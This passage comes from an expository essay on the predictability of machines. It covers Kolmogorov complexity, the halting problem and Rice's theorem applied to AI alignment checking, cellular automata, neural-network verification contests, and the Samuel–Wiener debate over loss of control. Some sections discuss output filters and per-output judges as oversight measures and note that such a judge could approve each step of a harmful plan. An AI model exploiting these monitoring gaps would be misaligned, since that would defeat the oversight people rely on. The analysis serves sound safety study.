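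Both conditions are open to doubt. The restriction on what counts as a complete description excludes the machine's own table, although anyone can follow the table step by step to see what the machine does next. A network of two billion on-off cells has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could answer any question about its behaviour by working through them all. The infinite case does not show how fast the gap grows with size, or whether it is already wide for a system the size of the visual brain.

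### The wiring diagram as a description

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently gave "shortest description" an exact definition. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print the object. For a machine's behaviour, the program must instead give the same output as the machine for every input.

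Now take any machine M. One program that reproduces its behaviour consists of M's blueprint together with a simulator, a fixed program that reads a blueprint and carries out its steps. If the simulator is c digits long, then

K(behaviour of M) ≤ length of M's blueprint + c

The same simulator works for every machine made from the same kinds of part, however large, and for formal neurons it needs only a few lines of code. A machine's blueprint and the simulator together describe its behaviour, so the description never needs to be much longer than the blueprint. The reversal that von Neumann described in Illinois therefore cannot happen if difficulty is measured by length.

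His more cautious suggestion of 1948 still holds, because the two lengths can be almost equal. Suppose a device stores an arbitrary table of answers for ten yes-or-no inputs, with one binary digit for each of the 1,024 combinations. There are fewer short programs than possible tables, so fewer than one table in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the table. For nearly all such devices, no description of the behaviour is much shorter than the table.

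The visual brain is unlikely to be like this. The human genome holds about six billion binary digits, which would fill fewer than 800 of the million-character volumes, while the wiring would fill at least 15,000. The genome does not fix every connection, since chance and experience also shape the brain. But the genome and the chemistry of a cell are probably a much shorter description of the inherited part of the visual system than the wiring is.

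In indirect design, too, the procedure for building a system can be shorter than a full description of the system. Suppose a game-playing network starts from random weights and improves only by playing against itself. If the training is exactly repeatable, every weight is determined by the training program and the random seed, the number used to generate its random choices. The program and seed can be far shorter than the list of weights, but learning from them how the network plays requires repeating the training or finding a shortcut.

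No one is likely to prove that a particular brain or network has no shorter description. Chaitin showed in the 1970s that every consistent set of axioms has a limit, and the axioms cannot prove that any particular object needs a program longer than that limit. For the axioms mathematicians normally use, the limit is tiny compared with a description of a brain's wiring. Someone could refute von Neumann's suggestion by finding a shorter description, but failing to find one would not confirm it.

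### Short descriptions that take a long time to use

A description can be complete and still take a very long time to use. In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), the physicist Charles Bennett defined an object's logical depth as the time its shortest program, or one nearly as short, takes to produce it. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is usually shallow too, because its shortest program just prints a stored copy. An almanac that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century is deeper. It contains no more information than the laws of motion and one set of starting positions, but it saves its owner much calculation.

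A handbook of everything a machine can do is like the almanac, and the machine's blueprint is like the laws of motion. Suppose a designer wants to know whether any setting of a circuit's 64 switches lights its one lamp. The blueprint may fit on a few pages, and it determines the answer, which is just yes or no. But trying every setting at a billion a second would take nearly six centuries, and for some circuits designed for cryptography nobody knows a much faster way. Bennett's measure applies to whole objects like the handbook rather than to a single yes or no, but in both cases the difficulty is the amount of work, not the length of the result.

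Some of von Neumann's own wording fits the claim about work better than the one about length. In Illinois he spoke of cases in which "doing a thing is quicker than describing it", and he said that the properties of simple objects are easier to predict than the objects are to build. The claim about work is true of many machines, but not for every question about them. If the lamp's only wire is broken, a glance at the blueprint shows that the lamp can't light, however many switches there are.

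A footnote in *Intellectual Origins of the McCulloch–Pitts Neural Networks* contrasts neural networks with the older approach to artificial intelligence, which requires an explicit logical description of the wanted behaviour. A network doesn't need one because its pattern of connections already contains a complete description implicitly, but getting an answer out of that description may take a great deal of work.

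### Did von Neumann foresee helpless builders?

Some later writers have treated the conjecture as a warning about technology. In *Living with Uncertainty*, an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) say von Neumann prophesied that people who build automata would soon be as helpless before them as before complex natural phenomena. They add that future engineers will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. Dupuy (2005) repeats the prophecy almost word for word in *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse* and cites his own book, *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000).

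Von Neumann made no such prophecy in the lecture's passages on visual likeness and complication, or in the printed discussion, though he may have said something like it elsewhere. But in 1948 he thought it unlikely that anyone could build automata much more complex than those of the day without a very advanced theory of automata and information, and he said the lack of one was already holding people back.

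His closest remark to the prophecy is that people are "moving much more in the dark" with their automata than nature appears to be with its organisms. He was talking about how each handles faults. Engineers stopped a computer at the first fault because they feared worse would follow, whereas an organism keeps working and repairs itself gradually.

Dupuy and Grinbaum also place the reversal at the threshold of complication, above which machines can build their equals. Von Neumann discussed the reversal and the threshold separately in the lecture, and neither requires the other. The 29-state automaton can build its equal, yet one short sentence is enough to describe this behavior. A device that stores an arbitrary table of answers cannot build anything, but it may have no description shorter than its table. Dupuy and Grinbaum illustrate the reversal by quoting *The Economist* on engineers who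 will not know how to make nanomachines until they start building them, but von Neumann's conjecture is about machines that people could build and still struggle to describe.

At the start of the discussion in Pasadena, McCulloch took the opposite view. He said that he envied von Neumann, whose machines came with a blueprint of what they were supposed to do and how, whereas psychiatrists faced "an alien, or enemy's, machine". Von Neumann did not reply in the printed record, but Gerard spoke next and asked about something else, so von Neumann's silence is only weak evidence that he agreed.

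Even if the conjecture were true, designers would not be helpless, because they can guarantee some of a machine's behaviour without describing all of it. Von Neumann argued along these lines when the biologist Paul Weiss doubted that anyone could build in corrections for the countless disturbances that a nervous system survives. He replied that a designer needs to foresee only the general types of error. If a circuit works whenever every resistor is within 10 per cent of its design value, it will survive any treatment that keeps the resistors in that range, including treatments nobody thought of.

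He had also calculated how reliable three machines would be if they compared results after every operation and continued with the majority's answer. A single machine that errs once in ten billion operations would make about a hundred errors in a problem of a trillion operations. Three such machines would have about one chance in 33 million of failing on the same problem, if their errors are independent.

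## What logic and computing time put beyond prediction

Gödel's example supporting von Neumann's conjecture rests on Turing's proof that no mechanical method can predict everything a universal machine will do. Turing's 1936 paper dealt with machines that print endless strings of digits. Textbooks now usually prove a closely related result about whether a program halts or runs forever.

It can be hard to tell whether even a very short program will halt. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false, and nobody knows whether it is. A program that could tell whether any other program halts would settle this and many other open problems in mathematics.

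Suppose someone has written such a program, H. Given the text of any program and an input for it, H always finishes and correctly outputs either "halts" or "runs forever". The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
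3. Run D with D's own text as the input.
4. If D stops, H must have output "runs forever" for this very run, which is wrong. If D loops, H must have output "halts", which is also wrong.

So H cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, and anyone can build the matching D for any candidate. As in von Neumann's automaton, the same text serves both as a program and as data.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this. But if it is still running after a year, that alone does not show whether it will stop the next day.

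### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American logician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to a wide range of other questions about a program's behaviour. His theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, shows that any such decision program could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose the property is "outputs 7 for at least one input", and q is a program that has it. To find out whether a program p halts on input x, one can write a program M that, on any input, runs p on x, discards the result, and then does what q would do on that input.

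If p halts on x, M behaves exactly like q and so has the property. If p runs forever, M never reaches the second stage, outputs nothing, and lacks the property. Deciding whether M has the property therefore decides whether p halts. If a program that outputs nothing does have the property, as with "never outputs 7", the proof uses a q that lacks it, so M has the property exactly when p runs forever.

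Rice's theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as its length. It also does not cover whether a program halts within a thousand steps, which anyone can check by running it for that many steps.

### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but they do not show that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, a beginner can prove that a loop counting down from ten halts. A checking program that is allowed to output "don't know" can also be useful without contradicting either theorem.

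The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory and no further input has 2^m possible states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. So running it and counting the steps is enough to decide whether it halts.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking a finite computer this way takes a much bigger one. But the checker needs only about twice as much memory as the machine it checks, enough to hold a copy of that machine and a counter. The method is useless for all but tiny machines because it takes too long.

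Melo and his co-authors apply both the theorems and their limits to AI. They assume a "judge" program that takes an AI system's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A system counts as aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every system whether it is aligned. Their informal version of the proof adapts D, replacing "halts" with "aligned". It uses a system that contains the code of a supposed alignment verifier, runs the verifier on the system's own text, and produces an unacceptable output if the verifier passes it.

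But designers can start with components proven to satisfy the judge, rather than with an arbitrary system. Melo and colleagues propose combining a finite set of such components using only operations proven to preserve this property. Any system built this way in a finite number of steps also satisfies the judge, so designers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems.

The main example is a filter that runs the judge on each output as a neural network produces it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a fixed output that the judge accepts. Someone could in principle check the network on all 2^L possible inputs of L bits instead, but there are soon too many to check, and filtering takes much less computation. The filter’s designer needs to know only that the network halts, which an ordinary neural network always does because it performs a fixed number of additions,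 multiplications and simple functions.

Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model produces text piece by piece until it generates a marker that ends the text. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so engineers impose a maximum length. If a programmer then puts the model inside an outer loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting until it marks its task as finished, the whole system may again never halt. The paper proposes a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, and gives 2 to the power 80 as an example of a tractable limit. That limit is generous, since a million computers that each took a billion steps a second would need 38 years to reach it.

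The authors acknowledge that they are restating established theorems and present no experiments. Their guarantee is sound but only as good as the judge, and they regard writing the judge as the main practical difficulty. A judge that looks at one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan. The argument does establish that undecidability does not rule out checking a particular trained network with a fixed input size, though the computing time required remains the obstacle.

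### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Even when a question has a computable answer, the only way to get it may be to run the system. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram called a system computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut for predicting it, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running them all. He suspected that such systems were common in nature and explained why science had made so little progress with complex phenomena.

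Wolfram's standard examples are one-row cellular automata in which each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Each rule's number is the eight-digit binary number formed by the middle cell's new values for the neighbourhoods 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, in that order. The rule behind the nested triangles, in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, gives 01011010, or 90.

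Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each new cell is the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 for an odd sum and 0 for an even one. In Pascal's triangle, each number is also the sum of the two above it. Starting from a single live cell at position 0, the cell at position x after t steps is therefore the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2) modulo 2, meaning 1 if the coefficient is odd and 0 if it is even. Cells for which t + x is odd are always 0. After six steps, the others are:

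| Position x | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(6, (6+x)/2) | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Cell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At x = 2, for example, the coefficient is C(6, 4) = 15, which is odd, so the cell is on.

Using this doesn't require calculating large coefficients, because C(t, k) is odd exactly when every binary digit that is 1 in k is also 1 in t. In the example, 4 is 100 and 6 is 110, so C(6, 4) is odd. After 1,048,576 steps, the row is more than two million cells wide, and t in binary is a 1 followed by twenty 0s. Only k = 0 and k = t pass the test, so exactly two cells are on, one at each end. Finding this by running the rule would take about a trillion cell updates.

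In Rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of its left neighbour. From one live cell, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and no one has found a pattern in it. Wolfram has offered prizes for answering three questions about the column: whether it ever becomes periodic, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its nth cell always takes at least about n steps. Finding that cell by running the rule takes about n² cell updates, so, as *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) points out, any method that beats n² would be interesting. Even if the answer to the third question is yes, there could still be a method that finds the millionth cell in about a million steps instead of a trillion updates.

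The evidence against a shortcut for Rule 30 is suggestive but thin. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) rules out a centre column that settles on one value, but not one that settles into a longer repeating pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) proves that a machine that reads the binary digits of n from the lowest upwards and outputs the nth cell needs at least 8,191 states. Rule 90's test needs only two, because a machine reading the digits of t and k side by side has to remember only whether it has met a mismatch. So Rule 30 has no shortcut as simple as Rule 90's, but the result doesn't cover other kinds of method.

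Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. In Rule 22, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells in its neighbourhood is 1. The rule is not a simple sum like Rule 90, yet *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) derives an exact formula for the pattern it produces when started from a single 1. The derivation depends on Rule 22's left-right symmetry, which Rule 30 lacks.

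### Why predicting Rule 110 is hard

There are proofs for Rule 110, which is as simple as the other rules. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for turning any Turing machine into a starting row. The row has one repeating pattern on the left and another on the right, with the data between them. Moving patterns carry the data across the row, and the computation happens when they collide.

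Cook's original construction seemed to need exponentially more steps than the machine it simulated. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that a polynomial number is enough, so the steps needed grow no faster than a fixed power of the machine's running time. Figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply that Rule 110 takes on the order of t² log t steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine.

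That improvement let Neary and Woods prove that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it with very little computation. The prediction problem gives a starting row, a cell, and a number of steps t no greater than the length of the row, and asks whether the cell is on after t steps. The proof runs as follows:

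1. Only cells within t places of the chosen one can affect it in time, so running the rule takes about t² updates. The problem is therefore in P.
2. Take any other problem in P. Some Turing machine solves it in polynomial time.
3. Write that machine and its input as a starting row for Rule 110. This is a routine translation.
4. Rule 110 imitates the whole run in polynomial time, and the state of one particular cell at the end gives the machine's answer.
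5. Any fast way to predict that cell is therefore a fast way to solve the original problem.

With the older construction, step 3 would have required an exponentially long row, so the translation would have taken more work than solving the problem.

If many processors could together predict Rule 110 in far fewer steps than t, the same would be true of every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt this, but no one has disproved it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and concludes that computing a distant cell requires simulating each step in sequence. That is too strong, because small shortcuts exist. For example, a computer can advance the row 10 steps at a time by using a table of what every possible stretch of 30 cells becomes after 10 steps, which has about a billion entries.

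A different argument rules out a shortcut for Rule 110 as large as Rule 90's, without relying on an unproved assumption. The work in Rule 90's test grows only with the number of digits in t. If some method could predict Rule 110 with so little work from every starting row, then by Neary and Woods's translation, computers could do any long calculation in a tiny fraction of the time. That is impossible, because Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems a computer can solve in a given time cannot be solved much faster.

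This limit applies to methods that must work from every starting row, just as the halting result applies to methods that must work for every program. A particular row may be easier to predict. Starting from one live cell, Rule 110 produces a complicated pattern for nearly 2,800 steps and then settles into a form that is easy to predict, though Wolfram had to run it to learn this. Questions with no time limit can be harder still. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) repeats Cook's example that no method can decide, for every central stretch of the starting row, whether a certain moving pattern called F will ever appear.

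### Predicting only the coarse features

People who want a forecast rarely need the state of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram on this point in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They looked for ways to discard detail so that what remained would follow a simple rule of its own.

Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and gives every possible block pattern a coarse value. They then run the original rule for N steps. If the new coarse value of a block depends only on the old coarse values of that block and its two neighbours, the coarse values form a cellular automaton themselves. Converting the starting row to coarse values and running the coarse rule then gives the same result as running the original rule and converting at the end. If the condition fails, they try another block size or another set of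 coarse values.

Rule 146 shows how this can work. Its patterns look random, but if you group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as live only when all three cells are live, it turns into Rule 128, in which a cell stays live only if it and both neighbours are live. This works because three live cells in a row under Rule 146 can come only from five live cells in a row one step earlier. A run of 100 live cells therefore loses one cell at each end at every step and is down to two after 49 steps, whatever happens around it.

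Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules, but the coarse rule can be as complicated as the original, so coarse-graining a rule does not necessarily make it predictable. They failed with the other 16, including Rule 30, and did not know whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. No one has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible, either.

Rule 110, the only one of the 256 that they regarded as proven irreducible, has a predictable version that they call trivial. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. If blocks with that pattern count as 1 and all others as 0, every coarse cell is 0 from the first coarse step onward. Yet this result holds for every starting row and for all time, in a system whose behaviour no one can predict in general. A designer who needed only to rule out 01010 could do so with a few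 lines of checking. But designers cannot choose which features will turn out to be predictable, and the one they care about may be like F.

### Checking neural networks

People who verify neural networks also ask narrow questions. They ask whether any input in a specified region leads to an output in a specified forbidden set. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies this question for networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which turns its total input z into max(0, z).

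They argued that the question is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Here a proposed solution is an input, which the computer checks by running the network once.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translated a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. "Not C" is 1 − C, and for a clause with terms a, b and c, the network computes

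1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

The result for each clause is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if at least one is 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. An input that produces a total of n satisfies the formula, so a method that always found such an input, or proved that there was none, would solve 3-SAT.

The inputs must also be kept from taking values between 0 and 1. The part of the network that Katz and his co-authors added for this purpose does not work as printed, because it allows an input of 0.5. The theorem is still true, because the error can be fixed by requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero for each input x. When x is between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at 0 and 1. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange published a repaired proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer.

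The difficulty comes from the number of cases. Each ReLU is either on and outputs its total input, or off and outputs zero. Once it is fixed which units are on, the network is a set of linear equations that a computer can handle quickly. But n units have 2^n possible on/off combinations. Because the problem is NP-complete, no method can solve it quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The networks people train may still be easier than the worst cases.

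Katz and his co-authors tested their program, Reluplex, on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLUs. For 42 of the networks, it proved that they never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching within a specified range of speeds. The 42 proofs together took 52,080 splits into cases and less than eight hours, although each network has 2 to the power 300 combinations of ReLU states. Reluplex also found an input for which one network disagreed with the table of advice it was supposed to reproduce. It ran out of time before determining whether a network would ever advise a sharp turn when the two aircraft were far apart in height.

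Newer verifiers save work by calculating ranges. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a − b), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Then a − b must lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so the unit is always on and the verifier can skip the case where it is off. The verifier carries such ranges through the network to the output. If they are too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again. Small regions of inputs are easier to check because fewer units could be either on or off.

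### What verifiers could handle by 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on the field's annual contest, in which 13 tools competed that year. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The aircraft networks are now a routine test, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Another test uses 3-SAT formulas turned into networks, much as in the hardness proof. Their correct answers are known in advance, so they can expose bugs in the verifiers.

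The 94 per cent success rate calls for some caution because participants propose the problems and vote on which ones count, and a deliberately simple tool solved 1,551 of them. The organisers also do not know the right answer to most problems, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that others can check as a long-term goal for the competition. The second-placed tool, which solved 3,108 problems, was itself designed indirectly, as its developers had an AI coding system write it over two months.

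The sizes of the networks depend heavily on the type of question.

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Advice across ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 of its range |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Same label when between one pixel and all of them change slightly |

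Only 18 of the problems involve the largest network. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, so the contest's transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of images correctly.

Designers can also train a network to be easier to verify, which is one way of choosing a class that permits proofs. This training reduces accuracy. One such network in the contest classifies 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95 per cent. For 66 per cent of the images, a verifier could prove that the label is right and stays right under changes of up to 2/255. α,β-CROWN still failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six such networks within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

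Language models are much further out of reach. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run a model and look at its outputs. To prove something about every text up to a given length, such a verifier may have to try them all. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten pieces.

Looking inside the model helps, but so far only for very small changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2's choice of next word piece stays the same when the numbers that represent a text change by up to 0.002. With one safety margin, the method certified 54 per cent of 50 samples. A wider margin, which removed the false certificates found in testing, reduced this to 40 per cent. Because the margin comes from tests, these certificates are weaker than Reluplex's proofs.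 They also cover very little, since replacing one word with another would usually change the numbers by far more than 0.002.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) gives exact proofs at GPT-2's scale for one task, closing quotation marks, on a specified set of texts. The proofs apply to a modified model that the researchers built for the purpose, not to the mechanism that GPT-2 learned, and the paper includes a counterexample from outside that set.

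## Whether a machine can do what its designer did not put in

Undecidability and computing time limit what people can work out about a program in advance. If an older argument is right, these limits hardly matter, because a machine only follows instructions that people wrote and so can produce nothing they did not put in. Ada Lovelace gave the classic statement of this argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

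Later writers often turn this into the slightly stronger claim that a machine can do *only* what people know how to order it to do. Lovelace denied that the engine could originate a truth, but in the same note she expected it to help science indirectly, because rearranging and combining formulas would show people old subjects in a new light.

### Turing's replies

Turing took up the objection in 1950 and agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace simply had no evidence of originality in the machines she knew. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have too, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

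He also answered two variants. He replied to the claim that machines never do anything really new by saying that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He rejected the claim that machines never surprise anyone because they often surprised him.

Turing's surprises are weak evidence on their own, because a more careful person would have had fewer of them from the same machines. He admitted that they came largely from hurried calculations. For example, he would assume that two voltages were equal and then forget he had assumed it.

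Turing's better point is that the objection rests on a false assumption. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If that were so, anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can force a win, which is still an open question. Working out consequences takes effort, so a machine that does it can tell people something new even if they supplied every premise.

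Learning makes it even harder to know what a machine will do, and Turing expected even the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of its inner state. He noted that such a machine can look paradoxical, because its rules must already cover every history it could have, which seems to leave nothing for learning to change. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold for a time, and suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. For example, MENACE, Michie's matchbox machine, learns by changing the number of beads in each box according to a fixed rule.

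### Ashby's chess player

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1950 that a chess machine might well defeat the designer of its program. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) reprints the passage. A machine could win with no better judgment than its designer's, by examining more positions and never overlooking a piece. It is harder to say whether its judgment could also become better than the designer's.

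The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued in *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952) that a machine can do what its designer did not put in. If a machine follows only the strategy that its designer can state, its strategy is no better than his. But the designer can add a source of random variation, such as a Geiger counter, and a rule that keeps only the variations that lead to wins. The Geiger counter provides no information about chess, and the designer needs to know only enough to tell a win from a loss. Given enough games, the strategy that survives can be better than any he could have written down. Natural selection is a precedent, since it produced the human brain without a designer.

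The extra skill comes from the games. Each result carries a little information about which strategies work under the rules of chess. The designer did not have that information when he built the machine, but he included a way to collect it.

Ashby's scheme can take too long. Suppose a good strategy depends on 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. A machine that tries whole combinations at random needs about a million attempts on average. If it can test each choice separately and keep the right ones, it needs about 40. Real games fall in between, because choices affect one another and a good choice can still be followed by a loss. A learning machine therefore needs some sign of progress well before a game ends.

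### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time was enough for a computer to learn to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program could not search to the end of a game. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move and take 10²¹ centuries at three billion choices a second. The program usually looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were possible. It scored each position it reached, then worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program.

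The score was a weighted sum of terms, each measuring one feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces could move. Samuel fixed the term for piece advantage himself and made a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. For the rest, he wrote a list of 38 terms, from which the program chose 16 to use at any one time. The program also set how much each term counted and whether it counted for or against a position.

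The program learned by comparing the score it had given a position at its previous move with a score it got by looking ahead from the current position. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the terms that had contributed positively to it should have had more weight. The program kept a running correlation between the sign of each term's contribution and the sign of these errors. It gave the term with the strongest correlation the largest coefficient and reduced the others by powers of two. If two terms had correlations of 0.6 and 0.25, for example, the program rounded their ratio of 2.4 down to 2 and used that as the exponent, so the first term counted 2², or four, times as much as the second. A negative correlation reversed a term's sign.

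A term that had the weakest correlation eight times went to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front replaced it. When the program played against itself, one copy, Alpha, adjusted its scoring after every move, while another, Beta, kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta switched to Alpha's scoring. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading coefficient to zero, on the assumption that Alpha's adjustments were going in the wrong direction.

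The method works because looking ahead makes a crude score more reliable. Samuel described the aim as making the score of the current position resemble the score at the end of the most likely line of play. The program thus learned to estimate from the position alone what it would otherwise have had to search for. It learned from the rules of checkers, not from Samuel's skill at the game, and he chose not to give it standard openings. It also didn't need Ashby's Geiger counter, because it got its variation by working through the reserve list.

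In an early series of 28 games, at least 20 different terms had the largest coefficient at some point. Two of them lost first place and later returned to it with their signs reversed, so the program now penalised a feature it had once rewarded, or the reverse. Samuel had written the list of terms, but he did not know which ones mattered. He had found some by accident, including one that measures how far the pieces spread out from a diagonal of the board.

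Beating Samuel was a modest standard, though. Samuel reported that good amateurs called the version that learned in this way "tricky but beatable", and it stayed weak in the opening and the endgame. Its most famous game was a 1962 win against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut whom IBM's publicity described as one of the country's best. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the game with Samuel's notes and later comments by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook analysed it in the 1990s. Samuel marked the program's 25th move as a masterstroke that made the win certain. Chinook's analysis showed that it was a terrible blunder that would have let Nealey draw with the correct reply. Samuel could not tell from the program's play whether it had played the position well or got lucky.

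### The exchange in *Science*

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) used checkers programs as evidence that machines can be both original and dangerous. Wiener, a mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He held that the new programming techniques deprive designers and operators of an "effective understanding" of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions and of the purpose of many of its moves.

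He did not claim that such machines are impossible to understand. He thought it might well be true that people can always comprehend the elements of a machine's behaviour sooner or later. His argument was about speed:

1. Over a limited range of tasks, a machine acts far faster than a person.
2. Understanding what it does may take a person at least as long as the machine takes to do it, and possibly years or generations longer.
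3. To prevent a disaster, someone must know in time that the machine is going wrong and what to do about it.
4. People can therefore lose control of a machine even if they are able to switch it off.

Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but send back no sense of where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. A driver who reacts too slowly has the same problem, since the brakes work but the car hits the wall before the driver uses them.

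Samuel's checkers program shows how much faster a machine can calculate than a person can check its work. It ran on an IBM 704, which could do up to 12,000 additions a second, and it usually had about 30 seconds for a move. In that time the machine could do up to 360,000 additions, which would take a person 100 hours to check at one a second. This difference in speed is harmless in checkers because the program waits for its opponent after every move. Wiener's argument applies to machines that keep acting while people are still trying to understand them.

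It also assumes that people need to follow the machine's steps to know when to intervene, which is often untrue. A fuse cuts off the current without identifying what went wrong, and a filter can check a neural network's outputs without tracing how the network produced them. These safeguards work only for dangers that someone has described in advance. Wiener was most worried about consequences "outside the frame of the strategy of the game", which designers are least likely to have described.

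Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from rare malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from these by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

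### Cause, foresight and aims

"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that program and data cause every output, that the designer could have foreseen every output, or that the machine has no aims except the designer's. Samuel's reply shifts between these meanings. Checkers programs beat their programmers, and Wiener also concluded too quickly from this that such programs escape "completely effective control". Samuel lost to his program, but he could stop it, change its scoring by hand or return it to an earlier state whenever he liked.

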